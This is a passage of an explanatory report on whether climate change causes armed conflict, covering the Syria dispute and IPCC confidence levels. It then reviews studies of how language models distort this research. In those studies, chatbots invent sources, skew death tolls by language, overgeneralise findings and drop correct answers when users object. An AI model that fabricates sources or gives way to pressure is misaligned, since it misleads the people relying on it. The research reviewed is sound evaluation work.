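| To date | Non-climatic factors dominate. In some regions weather and climate extremes have had "a small, adverse impact" on the length, severity or frequency of conflicts within states, but "the statistical association is weak" | Medium |
| Until 2040 | Socioeconomic conditions and governance will drive violent conflict more than climate change will | Medium |
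| Overall | Climate's influence on conflict is "relatively weak" compared with other socioeconomic factors | High |
| Long term | The risk of conflict would decline if development reduced its non-climatic causes | Medium |
| Higher warming | Extremes, particularly drought, "will increasingly affect violent intrastate conflict" | Medium |

The IPCC has high confidence in only one of these findings, that climate matters less than other factors. Quoting only the third row or only the last row would be accurate but misleading. The first row is also easy to misreport. Its medium confidence applies to the whole sentence, including the weakness of the association, and not to the claim that climate change causes war. The sentence is about weather and climate extremes, and it does not attribute them to human-caused warming. Hulme accused the expert panel of blurring this distinction.

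Scartozzi observes in *How Robust Is the Evidence* that many scholars have scrutinised the IPCC's reporting on climate and security, but few have paid attention to its confidence levels. Summaries tend to drop them. Toda Peace Institute's *What Do We Know About Climate Change, Peace and Conflict* lists the IPCC assessment's key messages, and the first is that climate change increases the risk that armed conflicts within states break out and continue. This message includes no confidence level and doesn't mention a weak association. The second message adds that political and economic factors matter far more, but a reader who stops after the first would get a different impression from someone who read the IPCC's own sentence.

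### Four accounts of how drought leads to violence

Rankings of causes leave out how the causes work. Suppose the rains fail in a poor farming district, and a year later some of its young men have joined an armed group. Researchers have offered at least four explanations of how the first event could lead to the second.

The oldest explanation is that people fight over scarce resources. Farmers and herders need the same wells and land, and drought leaves less of both. This fits some local violence well, particularly in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara where herders have to move with the rain, but it fits larger conflicts poorly. The expert panel found robust evidence and high agreement that water has led to cooperation more often than to war among reasonably well-functioning states.

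Many economists prefer an explanation based on income. A man who earns $60 a month from his farm has little reason to join a militia that pays $40, but he has a reason if drought cuts his income to $30. Economists call this a fall in the opportunity cost of fighting, meaning what a fighter gives up. Xie and colleagues cite several studies that fit this explanation. One linked lower income from livestock to a greater incentive to take part in violence. Another found that poverty after disasters in the Philippines made it easier for pro-government militias to recruit, so the explanation doesn't apply only to rebels.

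But the same drought may leave the militia unable to pay its $40. It can also raise food prices, which hurts city dwellers but helps any farmer who still has grain to sell. The panel accepted that economic shocks go together with conflict, but it rated the evidence that climate-related shocks lead to conflict as only limited to medium.

Political scientists often put more weight on the state. A drought shrinks the tax base just as more people need help, and a weak government may fail to provide it, or may help only its own supporters. On this account, violence results more from the unfairness than from the drought. Xie and colleagues list the conditions under which researchers have found a link between drought and conflict, including ethnic discrimination, dependence on farming, and a lack of wells, dams and irrigation. Researchers also have ample evidence of protests and riots after governments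 mishandled disaster relief.

These three accounts can all be true of the same district, but they predict different things. If scarcity is the problem, violence should break out between neighbours, near the wells. If lost income is the problem, the recruits should be people who lost income, wherever the fighting is. If the state is the problem, people should be angry at the government, and angriest where relief was unfair. Researchers cannot tell these accounts apart by measuring only rainfall and the number of battles, which helps explain why the panel had so little confidence in any mechanism.

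Political ecologists, who study how power shapes people's access to land and water, object to starting the analysis with the weather. They would ask who owned the land in a district, and why a dry year was enough to ruin particular people there. In the inland Niger delta of Mali, the geographer Tor Benjaminsen and colleagues traced fighting between farmers and herders to the spread of farmland across herding routes, a political vacuum and corrupt officials, and found that climate played little role. On this view, calling such fighting a "climate conflict" treats the results of land policy as an act of nature, which suits the officials responsible.

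This objection is serious, and useful in places like Mali, but it does not rule out a role for climate. Even if bad land policy explains who suffers in a drought, the drought explains why they suffered that year. To show that climate was irrelevant, researchers would have to show that the fighting would have been much the same in a year of good rain.

### Do researchers study only places at war?

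A related criticism concerns how researchers choose places to study. Adams and three co-authors (2018) searched for academic articles on climate and violent conflict published since 1990. They found 5,938 candidates and kept the 124 that dealt with the subject and named a location. They then tested which features of a country predicted how often the articles mentioned it.

Countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths since 1989 came up in studies of climate and conflict almost three times as often as others, other things being equal. Exposure to climate change made no significant difference. Kenya and Sudan came up most, with 11 mentions each. Adams and co-authors also looked at the ten countries most exposed to climate change and the ten with the highest scores for climate risk. None of these 20 was among the ten most studied, and 11 of them, including Haiti, Honduras and the Philippines,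 did not come up at all. Former British colonies were studied more, probably because they have better records and because English-speaking researchers find them easier to work in. Researchers call this kind of bias the streetlight effect, after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Studying only wars can make drought look like a cause even when it has no effect. Suppose that 100 countries have a drought and 100 do not, and that ten in each group go to war, so drought makes no difference to the risk. A researcher who studies only the 20 wars will find that ten followed a drought, and could write a plausible history of each in which the drought played a part. The researcher would never see the 90 countries that had a drought and stayed at peace. Adams and co-authors concluded that the literature overstates the link between climate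 and conflict. They also worried that this research stigmatises some places, especially Africa, as naturally violent.

Critics replied quickly. Levy (2018), in *Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate-conflict claims*, accepts that the sample is biased but denies that the bias must exaggerate the link between climate and conflict. In statistical work, such bias often understates a link. For example, if a study includes only students with top marks, hours of study will seem to matter little because their marks barely differ. Levy also points out that Adams and co-authors counted articles regardless of what the articles concluded. Two that they cited as examples of case selection had found that climate played little or no role.

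Hendrix, who peer-reviewed the article, takes a middle position in *The Sophomore Curse*. He finds the streetlight effect convincing, but notes that statistical studies normally include peaceful years and peaceful places within the regions they cover. He is also not persuaded that researchers have sinister reasons for their choice of countries, since researchers everywhere prefer to work where they speak the language and are unlikely to be arrested.

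Hendrix and Poinsatte (2019) re-examined the original finding in *Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research*, using a broader measure of scholarly attention based on searches of leading journals. They found weaker evidence that researchers favour places at war, and an even stronger streetlight effect. Contrary to Adams and co-authors, they also found that countries more exposed to climate stress get more attention.

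The charge is therefore stronger against case studies than against statistical studies. A regression that includes peaceful years can estimate how often drought passes without war, which even a careful history of one war cannot do. The best-known case study is about Syria, and Adams and co-authors note that researchers have written little about Jordan and Lebanon, which had the same drought but no civil war.

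### Syria, link by link

The argument about Syria is that warming worsened the drought, the drought ruined the crops, the ruined farmers moved to the cities, and their arrival helped start the uprising. Colin Kelley and colleagues argued for every step in 2015, and Jan Selby and colleagues criticized their argument in 2017.

Kelley's team showed that the drought in Syria was the worst since instrumental records began, and estimated that human influence on the climate had made a drought of that severity and length more than twice as likely. Selby's team replied that there was no clear and reliable evidence that human-caused climate change had contributed. Syria's rainfall varies widely from year to year, so it is hard to separate a trend from chance. Even Kelley's estimate leaves a large role for chance. If warming exactly doubled the probability of such droughts, half of them would have happened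 without it.

Researchers agree that harvests in Syria's north-east collapsed in 2008, but they disagree about how much of the damage the drought caused. Farmers there had been draining the groundwater for decades with official encouragement, and Kelley's team itself blamed unsustainable farming policies as well as the drought. Selby's team put more weight on policy, particularly the government's decision to cut fuel subsidies in 2008 and fertiliser subsidies in 2009. Irrigation pumps run on diesel, so the fuel subsidy cut made water more expensive during the drought. Marwa Daoudy, a Syrian scholar of international relations, also traces the farmers' vulnerability to government policy in *The Origins of the Syrian Conflict* (2020), drawing on interviews with Syrian officials and citizens.

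**Crop loss and migration.** The two sides disagree about how many people moved. Kelley's team wrote that as many as 1.5 million had left the countryside for the edges of the cities. Selby's team thought the number was closer to 40,000 to 60,000 families, or perhaps 300,000 people, and argued that the subsidy cuts had driven some of them out. For comparison, Syrian cities had recently taken in more than a million refugees from Iraq.

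The link between migration and the uprising is the weakest. Kelley's team argued that the crowded, neglected outskirts where the migrants settled became centres of unrest. That is plausible, but it does not show that the migrants protested or that the protests would have failed without them. Selby's team found no solid evidence that migration caused by drought had contributed to the war. The first large protests, in the southern city of Deraa, followed the arrest and torture of teenagers who had painted slogans against the regime.

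Kelley's team replied in the same journal and defended climate as a *contributing* factor. They had already written in their original paper that it was impossible to know whether the drought was a primary or substantial factor.

Later writers have not settled the matter. In *Climate change as a driver of armed conflict* (2026), a brief for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the political scientists Nina von Uexkull and Halvard Buhaug accept most of the causal chain, describing the worst drought on record, a collapse of farming, and large numbers of people moving to the cities. They reject only the last step, finding "little evidence that drought and displacement were important factors" in the protests. They think the protesters had political aims, as protesters did across the region, and that the regime's violent response turned an uprising into a war. Selby's team rejected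 the same conclusion, but also doubted the link to warming and the scale of the migration.

Xie and colleagues lean slightly toward the view that climate contributed to the war in Syria. They credit Selby, Daoudy and others with debunking or qualifying the strongest claims about Syria, but they also cite studies from 2020 and 2023 which suggest that unusually low rainfall was at least one driver of the war, alongside others that were presumably more important.

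A chain is also less certain than its links. Suppose that someone thinks each of the four links is 70% likely to hold, given the ones before it. The probability that all four hold is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24,

or about one in four. Yet the full story is more convincing to most people than any of its parts, because each step seems to explain the next. This calculation treats each link as simply true or false, when drought may have caused a little migration and the migration a little unrest. Allowing for degrees makes it more likely that climate played *some* part, and less likely that it played a large one.

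### From a doubtful chain to a public story

People can simplify the Syrian story for the public without lying. They turn "more than twice as likely" into "caused by climate change" and shorten "as many as 1.5 million" to "1.5 million". They leave out the subsidies and the groundwater because these take a paragraph to explain. Readers then see a series of events in the right order and naturally assume that each one caused the next.

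Specialists can make the same mistake. Xie and colleagues discuss the debunking of strong claims about Syria, then a few pages later use the country as an example of economic shocks. They write that drought ruined Syrian farming and drove large numbers of people into the cities, and that the resulting strain helped to bring on the war. They cite Kelley's paper without mentioning any dispute, so someone who read only this passage would not know about the earlier discussion.

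Officials usually call climate change a "threat multiplier". The phrase became popular after a 2007 report by retired American generals and admirals for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military. Scholars use it too. Koubi considers it more nuanced than the idea that climate causes war directly, because on this view the outcome depends on a country's politics and economy.

The term "threat multiplier" makes sense if taken literally. If drought raises the risk of war by a fifth, a country with a 10% risk goes to 12%, while a country with a 0.1% risk goes to 0.12%, an increase too small to notice. That fits the finding that climate matters mostly where conflict is already likely. But people who use the term seldom say how large the multiplier is, and a factor of 1.02 calls for very different policies than a factor of 3. The term also implies that climate always raises the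 risk, although Expert 8 thought that it had lowered the risk in a quarter of past conflicts. Selby's team concluded that Syria, the usual example, does not support the threat-multiplier view at all.

Von Uexkull and Buhaug's 2026 brief, which gives their own views and not the Commission's official position, shows how careful current advice to policymakers can be. It begins with two rising trends. The last ten years were the ten warmest on record, and 2024 had 61 civil and interstate conflicts, the most ever recorded. Von Uexkull and Buhaug then explain that, despite this parallel, scientists broadly agree that climate shocks on their own have limited influence on conflict in today's societies.

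They also find, with medium confidence, that climate affects the course of existing conflicts more consistently than the outbreak of new ones, and local violence more than major wars. They find that climate is a significant cause of migration, but that there is limited evidence that migration raises the risk of conflict, except in pastoral regions such as the Sahel. The step from migration to conflict in the Syrian account is therefore doubtful in general, as well as in Syria.

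For the near term, von Uexkull and Buhaug mostly recommend reducing the underlying risk that climate multiplies, through affordable insurance for people whose incomes depend on the weather, fair management of land and water, and governments that do not exclude ethnic groups. The arithmetic supports this advice. In the country where drought raises the risk from 10% to 12%, removing the effect of drought would return the risk to 10%, while halving the underlying risk would bring it to 6%, even with drought. But warming may increase the multiplier, and for the longer term they call cutting emissions the only sustainable strategy.

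## What do language models say about climate and conflict?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a systematic test of what language models say about climate and armed conflict. Such a test would put the same questions to several models many times and compare the answers with current research. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) comes fairly close. It tests models on records of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon, but the models had to classify the events, not explain them. It does show that wording can affect a model's answers. When the researchers reworded descriptions in delegitimising terms, the open model Olmo changed 37.5% of its classifications, though the sample was small and the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 54%.

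The other evidence is an informal trial on climate security research, several studies of related subjects, and an encyclopedia article that a model wrote. Much of it concerns models from 2023, which are now mainly of historical interest.

### Invented articles on climate security

Tobias Ide, a political scientist at Murdoch University in Perth who studies climate and conflict, ran the informal trial. In *Hallucinating Climate Security*, Ide (2025) notes that some studies count more than 1,000 articles on climate security, so a tool that could summarise them all would be useful. He asked ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to summarise academic literature, including issues of the Journal of Peace Research from 2012 and 2021. According to Krampe's (2025) reply, *AI’s Hallucinations Are a Warning—About Ourselves*, the chatbots invented articles and authors, badly misrepresented real research, and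 gave no hint of doubt.

Ide called the exercise "certainly anecdotal" in a note to colleagues, *GenAI and climate security* (2025). Companies also replace the models behind ChatGPT and Copilot every few months, so anyone who repeated the trial today would be testing different models.

Florian Krampe, who directs research on climate risk at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, agreed that nobody should use these chatbots as a primary source. But he thought Ide had used them naively, by asking about articles they could not read, instead of attaching the 13 articles and asking for a summary. Krampe then repeated the experiment with the paid version of Google's Gemini 2.5, which searched the web and found the correct tables of contents for both issues.

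Krampe is probably right about why the chatbots failed, but his rerun is weak evidence that a model with search would do the job well. A correct table of contents shows that the model found the right page, but not that it could summarise 13 articles fairly, which is much harder. Most people also ask questions the way Ide did, without attaching anything. Krampe himself called it a critical design flaw that the chatbots made up an answer instead of reporting that they could not read the source.

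The problem extends beyond climate security. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs heavily used research archives, has warned that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and other models lead people to search for records that do not exist. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives the nonexistent "Journal of International Relief" as an example.

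Inventing a source and presenting only one side of a debate are separate faults. An answer about Syria could cite Colin Kelley's paper and describe it correctly, but not mention that Jan Selby and others had disputed it. Another answer could give a fair account of both sides and still include a made-up reference. A reader can catch the made-up reference by looking it up, but would need to know the literature already to notice the omission. Searching the web should reduce invented references, because the model can copy titles from real pages, but it may not make answers less one-sided if those pages all take the same side.

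The misrepresented research in Ide's trial is closer to flattening the debate. If a model reports that a study found a link between drought and war when it found none, the answer hides a disagreement between researchers. The opposite mistake is also possible, and it would take far more questions to learn whether the errors tend to go one way.

### The same airstrike in two languages

The most careful study of a model's answers about war concerns death tolls. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) randomly chose 50 Israeli airstrikes against Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes against Kurds from a database of violent events. They asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, how many people each strike had killed, repeating the question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

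They then calculated the gap for each strike as

gap = (T − A) ÷ ((T + A) ÷ 2)

where A is the average death toll in the attacker's language and T is the average in the targeted group's language. The average gap was 34% between Hebrew and Arabic and 33% between Turkish and Kurdish, give or take 11 or 12 points. The formula divides by the midpoint of the two figures, so the gap is slightly smaller than it sounds. Answers of 83 deaths in Hebrew and 117 in Arabic would give a gap of 34%, although 83 is only 29% less than 117.

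In Hebrew and Turkish, GPT-3.5 was also much more likely to deny that a strike had happened or to describe a different event. Counting those answers as zero deaths raises the average gap to more than 50%.

GPT-3.5's death tolls were too high in both Arabic and Hebrew. Steinert and Kazenwadel checked the database against Arabic news reports and found that the death tolls matched. The lower Hebrew figures were therefore closer to the record, when the model gave a figure at all. The researchers think GPT-3.5 could not connect obscure strikes to the right numbers, and substituted numbers from deadlier, better-known attacks or running totals for a whole campaign. In Turkish, questions about strikes on Kurdish targets often produced a story about 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave, apparently a garbled version of a 2021 event in which, according to Turkey, Kurdish militants executed 13 Turkish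 captives.

The study's most important finding for research on climate and conflict is that a model can replace an obscure event with a famous one. A model with the same weakness might answer a question about drought and cattle raids in northern Kenya with an account that fits Syria instead. Nobody has checked whether any model does this.

The study used GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, and the authors' rerun with GPT-4 covered only ten strikes from each conflict. GPT-4 showed the same pattern but gave fewer exact numbers. The authors also warn that they may have chosen conflicts where a language gap is especially likely, because the two sides speak different languages. They told GPT-3.5 that it was an expert in quantitative military history, because a more ordinary instruction produced too many inexact answers. That was sensible for measuring the gap, but the study therefore cannot show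 how often the model would have expressed uncertainty without that instruction.

Newer work suggests that language still matters, at least for opinions. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found that in all three models tested, the balance between Russia-leaning and Ukraine-leaning answers about the war in Ukraine varied with the language of the question. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training, in English, French and Chinese, and concluded that geopolitical bias enters mainly during post-training. Steinert and Kazenwadel, by contrast, traced the gap they found to the training text. Both explanations may be right, because recalling a death toll is a different task from judging whose military action was justified.

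Famous disasters can also distort what current models report. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, satellite images from 43 disasters and asked whether the buildings were damaged. When the buildings were intact, the models wrongly reported damage 7.4% of the time. Naming the place, without mentioning the disaster, raised this rate to 12.6%. Naming a place with no well-known disaster instead lowered it to 2.5%, but also made the models miss more real damage.

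Correct place names did not make the models any better at telling damaged buildings from intact ones. A place name is still some evidence of damage, since buildings are more likely to be damaged where a disaster has struck. The effect of naming a place was larger for disasters the models had more information about. Even without a place name, the models reported more damage when they attributed an image to a country affected by conflict.

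Judging a photograph is very different from explaining a war, but a researcher could run a similar experiment with text by describing a drought, changing only the name of the country, and checking whether the model predicts more violence in Syria than in Jordan. A higher prediction for Syria could be reasonable, given the country's recent history. It would be harder to justify if the model also attributed a larger share of the violence to drought in Syria, given the same facts.

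### "Once upon a time"

Other studies asked models about climate change but not about war. In March 2023, Sommer and von Querfurth told the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to "Write a story on climate change" (*In the end, the story of climate change was one of hope*, 2024). They kept asking for new versions and stopped after only 14 stories, when further versions added nothing new. All 14 began "Once upon a time", and all but one ended happily.

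The stories contained no significant misinformation. They blamed carbon emissions, fossil fuels and deforestation, but attributed these to "humans" or "the people of the world", who had become careless and selfish. No story mentioned capitalism, economic growth or industrial farming, or that rich countries had emitted far more than poor ones. TU Dortmund's *New study on ChatGPT's climate narrative*, from the authors' faculty, says that social causes, among other things, remained "underexposed".

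This resembles the popular account of Syria, which leaves out fuel subsidies and land policy. Both keep the physical causes and omit the decisions of particular people. But asking for a story is a poor test of what a model can say about a subject, because a 380-word fairy tale has little room for economic history, and a human author might well have left it out too. When Sommer and von Querfurth asked for stories about "climate justice" in November 2023, ChatGPT wrote about unequal harm and responsibility. It could evidently produce this material, but did so only when the prompt pointed to it, which is little help to someone who doesn't already know what to ask.

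Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and colleagues used direct questions instead. Three researchers each asked four chatbots 14 questions about each of nine environmental problems, which produced 1,512 answers (*How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions*, Anthropocene, 2025). The chatbots were ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude-Instant and Claude 2, all since replaced. The problems included climate change, water scarcity and soil degradation, but not armed conflict.

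The researchers asked who causes each problem, who is most responsible, and whether the chatbot could "name some names". The answers mostly held governments responsible, gave businesses a smaller share, and overlooked investors. The chatbots recommended modest measures such as public education far more often than radical ones. Van der Ven adds in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* that nearly all the answers lacked the term "environmental justice". The newer chatbots were as biased as the older ones.

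These results show a consistent pattern of omissions, but it is less clear whether the omissions misrepresent the research. The team checked the answers for kinds of bias identified in earlier studies, rather than comparing them with the research on each problem. If most fisheries specialists favour modest reforms, a chatbot that also favours them is representing specialist opinion accurately. Showing that the answers flatten a debate would require knowing how much support the missing views have among specialists.

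A later study suggests the same. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reports that across 28,800 prompts, models were 7.5 times more likely to advise keeping the status quo than changing it, even when it was bad for the climate. This finding concerns advice, though, and a model that gives cautious advice could still describe a dispute well.

The best recent evidence on whether models get climate facts right is a test of up to 33 leading models, which UNESCO and University College London presented in November 2026. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that the models gave good answers but often abandoned them when a user disagreed. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), the best models answered 88% to 96% of basic questions correctly, but only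 71% to 77% of questions about whether particular evidence supported a scientific claim. Judging evidence is the more important skill for a disputed question like the one about Syria.

When users kept rejecting correct answers, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points in all 15 models tested this way. About 80% of the reversals came after the first objection. Answers about climate and conflict would be harder to score, because a model that changes its answer after a user objects might be giving in to pressure or rightly conceding that some researchers share the user's view.

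### What Llama 3.3 wrote from memory

LLMpedia's article *climate security* shows what a model writes about climate and conflict from memory. LLMpedia is a research project that has language models write encyclopedia articles without access to sources. Llama 3.3, an open model that Meta released in December 2024, wrote this one. It is a single article by an older model, so it can illustrate flattening but cannot show how common it is.

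The section on conflict is three sentences long. It states that climate security and conflict risks are "closely linked", and names sea-level rise, drought and extreme weather as threats to food, water and energy. It does not mention weak governments, excluded ethnic groups, inequality or recent wars, although most of these were near the top of the 2019 expert panel's ranking. The article mentions poverty elsewhere, but only as something international organisations are working to reduce. An article about climate security will naturally focus on climate, but a reader of this one would not learn that wars have other causes.

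The article also doesn't tell the reader that anyone disagrees. It names no conflict researcher from either camp, and attributes its "various studies" of conflict to two space agencies and the US weather and ocean agency. The people it does name are mostly politicians and campaigners. They include Vladimir Putin, cited in support of a sentence about governments recognising the need for cooperation. The article also leaves out a political dispute, in which Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution on climate change and security in December 2021, as New Security Beat reported at the time.

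The article hedges a little, with phrases such as "potential risks" and "has also been linked to". But it uses the same mild wording for every claim, so a reader cannot tell which are well supported. The phrase "closely linked" is also hard to reconcile with the IPCC's high-confidence finding that climate's influence is relatively weak.

Much of the text is a list of people and organisations, perhaps partly because of the format. LLMpedia extracts names from each article as possible subjects for further articles, and it found 99 in this one. The instructions may have encouraged Llama to mention many names. The same model might have given a more thoughtful answer to a person who asked whether climate change causes war.

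### Which losses has anyone tested?

This evidence is most relevant to the loss of competing causes, one of the three losses that make up flattening. In both the climate stories and the study of 1,512 answers, chatbots left out social or economic causes. But those were causes of environmental problems, and only the Llama article leaves out causes of war.

There is much less evidence on whether models overstate how sure researchers are of their findings. Ide's chatbots were overconfident about which articles existed, which is a different problem. Steinert and Kazenwadel deliberately discouraged vague answers. Whether models leave out expert disagreement is almost untested, because the questions in the UNESCO study had correct answers and the Llama article is a single example. A direct test would take few resources by the standards of this research. Researchers could ask current models whether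 climate change caused the war in Syria, repeat the question often enough to see how the answers vary, and compare them with the published dispute.

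## Do models drop uncertainty when they report science?

Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some give a model a scientific text and check whether its summary claims more than the text does. Others show it a finding and ask how confident experts are in it. The second test is more like answering a question about drought and war without any papers attached, because both require knowledge of the field, while summarising requires only careful reading. None of these tests focuses on conflict, so the evidence comes mostly from medicine, general science and climate science.

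### How a summary can widen a claim

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries with the original texts. Ten models wrote the summaries: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-4.5 from OpenAI, three versions of Anthropic's Claude, two of Meta's Llama, and DeepSeek. The original texts were 100 abstracts from medical journals such as The Lancet, 100 abstracts from general journals such as Nature, and 100 full medical articles.

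Peters and Chin-Yee classed a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity such as "most" or "75%" (as in "parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense where the past tense would limit it to the people studied, or recommended an action. They classed all other conclusions as restricted. A summary overgeneralised if it contained a generalised conclusion and the original did not. Two researchers classified every text. A third re-classified 100 of them without knowing which ones a model had written, and agreement was high.

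Here is how the scheme would apply to research on conflict. Suppose a study reports this invented finding:

> Most of the 40 districts had more communal violence in dry years than in wet ones.

| Summary | Class | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 40 districts have more communal violence in dry years. | Generalised | A finding about the past is now a claim about the present |
| Dry years bring more communal violence. | Generalised | The claim now covers everywhere, including districts where the study found no such pattern |
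| Dry years may bring more communal violence. | Generalised | "May" makes the claim less certain, but it still covers everywhere |
| Governments should prepare for communal violence in dry years. | Generalised | A description has become advice |
| Communal violence was more frequent in dry years. | Restricted | The 40 districts are gone, but the past tense remains |

In this field, changing a finding from past to present tense can make a true sentence false. The link between heat and civil war in Africa looked much weaker after 2002, so a finding that wars *were* more common in hot years does not show that they still are.

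The table also shows two things the scheme misses. The last summary passes, although a reader would no longer know that the finding came from 40 districts. The scheme also ignores the word "bring", which turns a pattern into a cause. It measures how broad a claim is, not how confident it sounds. Still, an overly broad claim does hide uncertainty, because the study did not establish whether the pattern held anywhere else.

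### Which models overgeneralised

All ten models summarised the same 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's summaries had one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
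| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because no version's summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. This recommendation is a little generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries doubled the number of generalised conclusions from 20 to 40, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance.

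They also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. That is true of Llama and Claude, whose three versions went from 19 to 31 to 40. But ChatGPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model they tested, did better than GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o. Ten models are too few to predict how the next one will perform.

The study reports that Llama 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion. That figure is a ratio of odds. Generalised conclusions appeared in 89 summaries and 20 abstracts, so they were about four and a half times as common in the summaries. The odds were 89 to 11, or about 8, for the summaries and 20 to 80, or 0.25, for the abstracts. Dividing these gives about 32, and the statistical model's adjustments raise it to 39.

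NEJM Journal Watch publishes specialists' summaries of new medical studies for other doctors. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised 100 of the articles it had covered, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in their summaries as in the human ones. If 30% of the human summaries had such a conclusion, for example, 68% of the models' summaries would, a little over twice as many. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. Press officers and journalists, who have more reason to make a study sound exciting, might well have done worse than the specialists.

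Asking the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (right-hand column). DeepSeek went from 46 to 87, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this may resemble the way people think of a pink elephant when told not to. A simpler explanation is that the request didn't mention scope. A model could have followed it by stating the conclusion more clearly and completely, which often makes a conclusion broader. Asking models to work step by step made no significant difference.

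Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word, did help. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Most chatbot users cannot change this setting.

A generalisation can be justified. More than half of the 200 original abstracts had a generalised conclusion, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported it. A summary also has to leave things out, and it can reasonably omit a drug's dose or a survey's dates if the reader would draw the same conclusion without them. But in research on conflict, the place and period usually affect the conclusion, because researchers have found different effects in different places and decades.

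### Do current models still overstate findings?

Nobody appears to have rerun this study on 2026 models. Related tests suggest that models still overstate findings, but the extent varies by model, and one leading model erred mostly towards caution.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how certain a claim sounds, not how broadly it applies. They asked models to paraphrase 397 scientific findings and to rewrite them in the style of The New York Times. A model judge (a language model that scores another model's output), GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each version with the original and chose the one that sounded more certain. Certainty is subjective, and the 129 people who checked a sample often disagreed with one another, but the judge's choices were closer to their average opinion than a typical individual's were.

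Five language models, most of them small, changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the findings when paraphrasing them and 44% to 75% when rewriting them as news. Journalists changed the certainty of 24% in their news versions, though they may have had different aims and more context. Three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two raised and lowered it about equally often.

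The larger models did not all err in the same direction. When they rewrote findings as news:

| Model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 therefore made findings sound less certain twice as often as it made them sound more certain. Understating certainty also distorts the findings, but it is not the distortion the paper's title suggests.

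The part of this study closest to Peters and Chin-Yee's work used 500 whole abstracts. The five models, most of them small, changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The direction of change is much clearer here than for single sentences. But Belem and colleagues did not validate this version of their measure as thoroughly against human readers.

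The two studies also reached different conclusions about remedies. In the newer one, asking a model to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty reduced the share of distorted news versions from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common. Setting the temperature to zero made the results worse. The studies measured different things in different models, so both may be right. But the newer result suggests that asking a model to be careful is not generally harmful, and that it helps to specify what to preserve.

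**Reports built from many sources.** A deep research agent is a model that searches, reads and writes a cited report over many steps. It has more chances to overstate findings because it has to combine studies that disagree. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems, including models with web search. For each main claim in a report, a model judge searched the report's cited documents for evidence for and against it, then scored the claim from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the claim was materially stronger or broader than the evidence.

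Across four sets of questions, 25% to 27% of the claims by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are rough, since a human annotator agreed with the judge on only 62% of the claims it had scored that high. But the gap between the best and worst systems is too large for this disagreement alone to explain.

Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that the problem was worse when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising. The systems left out qualifications to justify a choice. The question "Was it the drought or the regime?" also asks for a choice between two options.

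They also found that Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited and relied on search results for the rest. When they gave the model the full documents and instructions to match its claims to the evidence, the share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 61% to 25%. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less. A model has to read a caveat before it can report it, and may still leave it out unless asked to include it.

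Reading only an abstract may introduce a similar error. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, at least in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. A summary that is faithful to the abstract can therefore still overstate the paper. The study covered one model and a few journals, and its warning applies mainly outside the social sciences, so it may matter less for research on conflict.

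### Can models tell how sure the experts are?

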